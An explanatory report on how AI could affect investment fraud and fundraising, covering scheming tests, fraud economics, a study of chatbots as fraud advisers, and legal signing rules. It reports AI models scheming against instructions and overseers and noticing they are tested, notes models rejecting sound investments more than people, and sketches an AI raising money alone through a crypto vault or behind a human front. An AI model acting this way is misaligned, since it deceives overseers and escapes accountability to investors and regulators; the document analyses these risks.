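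Apollo had designed the simulation to tempt the model, so the test showed that GPT-4 could behave this way but not how often it would in a real job. Later tests mostly covered other tasks. In 2024 Apollo found that five of six newer models schemed against their instructions or overseers in at least one test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 to avoid covert rule-breaking, and the rate in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, which may have made them look better behaved than they are.

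An AI's account of its trading can be unreliable even when it isn't hiding anything. In Barton and colleagues' second group, some AI traders stated how far prices could move before the exchange closed their position by force. These traders bet as much as the others and had more frequent forced closures (5.8% against 1.2%). Barton and colleagues concluded that stating the distance was a sign of aggressive intent, not restraint. An investor should rely on the broker's record of an AI's trades, as with any other manager.

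### What AI makes cheaper for a fraudster

Software can now write a fund's brochure, website, monthly letters and answers to investors, and it can imitate a voice. Fraudsters could already do this with time and staff, but AI makes it cheaper, which matters most in frauds that take small sums from many people.

The average deposit per blockchain address in the alleged BG Wealth fraud was about $580. If each attempt to win over a victim costs $5 of someone's time, the fraudster breaks even when one in 116 succeeds. If software cuts the cost to five cents, one in 11,600 is enough.

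If AI makes convincing documents easier to produce, they also become weaker evidence of honesty. Suppose 20 of 1,000 managers are frauds, and 90% of honest managers but only 10% of frauds can produce a convincing set of documents. Then 882 honest managers and two frauds pass. If AI raises the frauds' success rate to 80%, 16 of them pass. An investor who checks the documents would reduce the chance of picking a fraud from 2% to about 0.2% in the first case, but only to about 1.8% in the second.

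None of this changes the records of an independent custodian or administrator. An investor can still ask it directly for the balance. The only threat cloned voices pose to this check is that someone on either side could be an impostor.

AI could also make misleadingly good trading records easier to produce. Software can run hundreds of small accounts at once, and its owner can show investors only the one that did best. Confirming that account's balance doesn't reveal the others.

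### AI as an adviser to possible victims

AI may also protect people who ask it about an investment before they pay. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) gave seven models 12 investment scenarios, six of them fraudulent or practically so. One offered 40% a year with no volatility. For comparison, 1,201 American adults acted as knowledgeable advisers and each judged one scenario.

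| First response to the fraudulent scenarios | AI models | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed it when the client asked neutrally | 0% | 13.3% |
| Endorsed it when the client was already enthusiastic | 0% | 14.1% |

In 1,680 conversations about these scenarios, the models never initially endorsed one, so their true rate of initial endorsement in such cases is probably below 0.2%. Their warnings were slightly stronger for enthusiastic clients, although Powdthavee had expected the models to tell those clients what they wanted to hear. When clients kept pushing, the models withdrew their warnings in 0% to 7.9% of cases, depending on the type of fraud. People said they had withdrawn theirs in 16% to 26% of cases.

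There are several reasons not to read too much into this:

- Powdthavee wrote the scenarios to match textbook frauds, so real ones would be harder to recognise. The models' warnings were weaker for the less obvious frauds, whose returns were only statistically implausible. Madoff's record was closer to those.
- The comparison group was members of the public, not professional advisers.
- The models date from 2024 and 2025. They also varied, and GPT-4o mini softened its warnings sharply when the client pushed back.
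- Another AI, GPT-4o, graded the answers and was itself one of the seven models. A second AI largely agreed with its grades.
- The models were also cautious about good investments. They endorsed sensible options such as an index fund 44% of the time, compared with 78% for people.

A chatbot also can't check whether the money exists. If a fraudster claims 8% a year with a few bad months, little in that description is suspicious, and the best advice would be to contact the custodian. Many victims never ask for a second opinion because a friend recommended the investment. Even so, a free adviser that reliably rejects promises of 20% a month would have been useful to many of the victims described earlier.

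### Who has to sign

An AI can't legally be an investment adviser in the United States, because the Investment Advisers Act applies to a "person", meaning a human being or a company. An authorised person signs Form ADV under penalty of perjury, and the form names the firm's owners and senior officers. A registered adviser must also appoint a chief compliance officer. In the European Union, at least two people must run a fully authorised fund manager.

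Banks and brokers add their own checks. Before opening an account, a US broker must collect the customer's name, address and identification number, plus a date of birth for an individual. If the customer is a company, the broker generally also has to identify the people who own or control it.

Law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that some US company laws might allow a company run by software to continue without any human members. Courts have hardly tested the idea, and such a company would still have trouble passing a broker's identity checks. The signature requirement also has limits, as the SEC's 38 suits over allegedly false Forms ADV show. A signature gives regulators someone to pursue only if the signer is real and within their reach.

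### Three routes to investors' money

One route is for a registered firm to use the AI openly. The firm and its officers are responsible for what the AI does. The AI's returns count as the firm's record, and under the SEC's marketing rule a new firm can carry over the results of an algorithm from an old one. Investors run their usual checks and also ask about the AI. In a poll of asset managers reported by DiligenceVault, about 70% said investors were asking whether they used AI, and about half said investors asked how they oversaw it. This route is the slowest for an unknown firm, but the only one that has raised billions.

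**A person stands in front of the AI.** Someone can legally open an account in their own name and let software choose the trades, if the platform allows it. That person bears the legal risk and controls the money, so the AI depends on their honesty. If they tell investors that they choose the trades themselves, they may be committing fraud even if the returns are real. A background check might find nothing wrong, because the person is real and may have a clean history. A person who didn't know they were working for an AI would be a weaker front, because they couldn't answer questions from banks, auditors and investors. Identity checks reveal who owns an account but not who chooses the trades, so this route is the hardest to detect at small scale.

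**An AI acting alone** couldn't use ordinary banks, brokers and funds, which leaves mainly crypto. Software with about $10,100 of crypto might be able to open a Hyperliquid vault, since the published steps don't include an identity check. To attract investors, it would also need returns that most models in the public contests failed to earn. Whoever built or ran the software might still be legally responsible. People supplied the money and ran the systems in the contests and tournaments described above, so none of them shows an AI raising money alone.

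### Likely sums and weakest checks

The table gives judgements, not measurements. They are based on the human cases in earlier sections and the AI results above, and they assume that a person or firm stands behind the AI.

| Source of money | With a real record | With an invented record | Weakest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail platforms | Two months to a year; usually under $100,000, occasionally millions | Weeks to months; usually small, but over $100 million with a large network of recruiters | Customers believe the returns on the operator's own screen |
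| Small private funds | One to three years; $1 million to $20 million | One to two years; $5 million to $20 million | Investors confirm the record through contacts the manager supplied |
| Institutions | One to three years and $100 million or more for a well-known firm; four years or more and tens of millions for an unknown one | Probably nothing if the custodian is independent; possibly large sums if the assets are real but overvalued | Prices and risk reports that the manager can alter |

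An AI acting alone would probably raise less than $100,000, and only from crypto investors. That figure is the least certain because nobody has reported a clear case of an AI doing this.

Invented records can raise money faster than real ones because the manager doesn't have to wait for the returns. There is also no firm limit on how much they can raise. Backward Hat allegedly raised $560 million in about four years by claiming to have a profitable AI, although its founders were human and it hardly traded. A fraudster may gain more by claiming that an AI does the trading than by having an AI that can trade.

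AI could raise or lower these estimates. By making persuasion easier, it should help frauds aimed at the public, where victims rarely contact a custodian. Honest chatbots may warn some of those victims, and software can help investors check more managers. AI would affect institutions less, because their strongest check depends on a bank's records. Honest fundraising would change most if a language model could reliably beat the market, but the model would still need a few years of results and a person to sign the forms.
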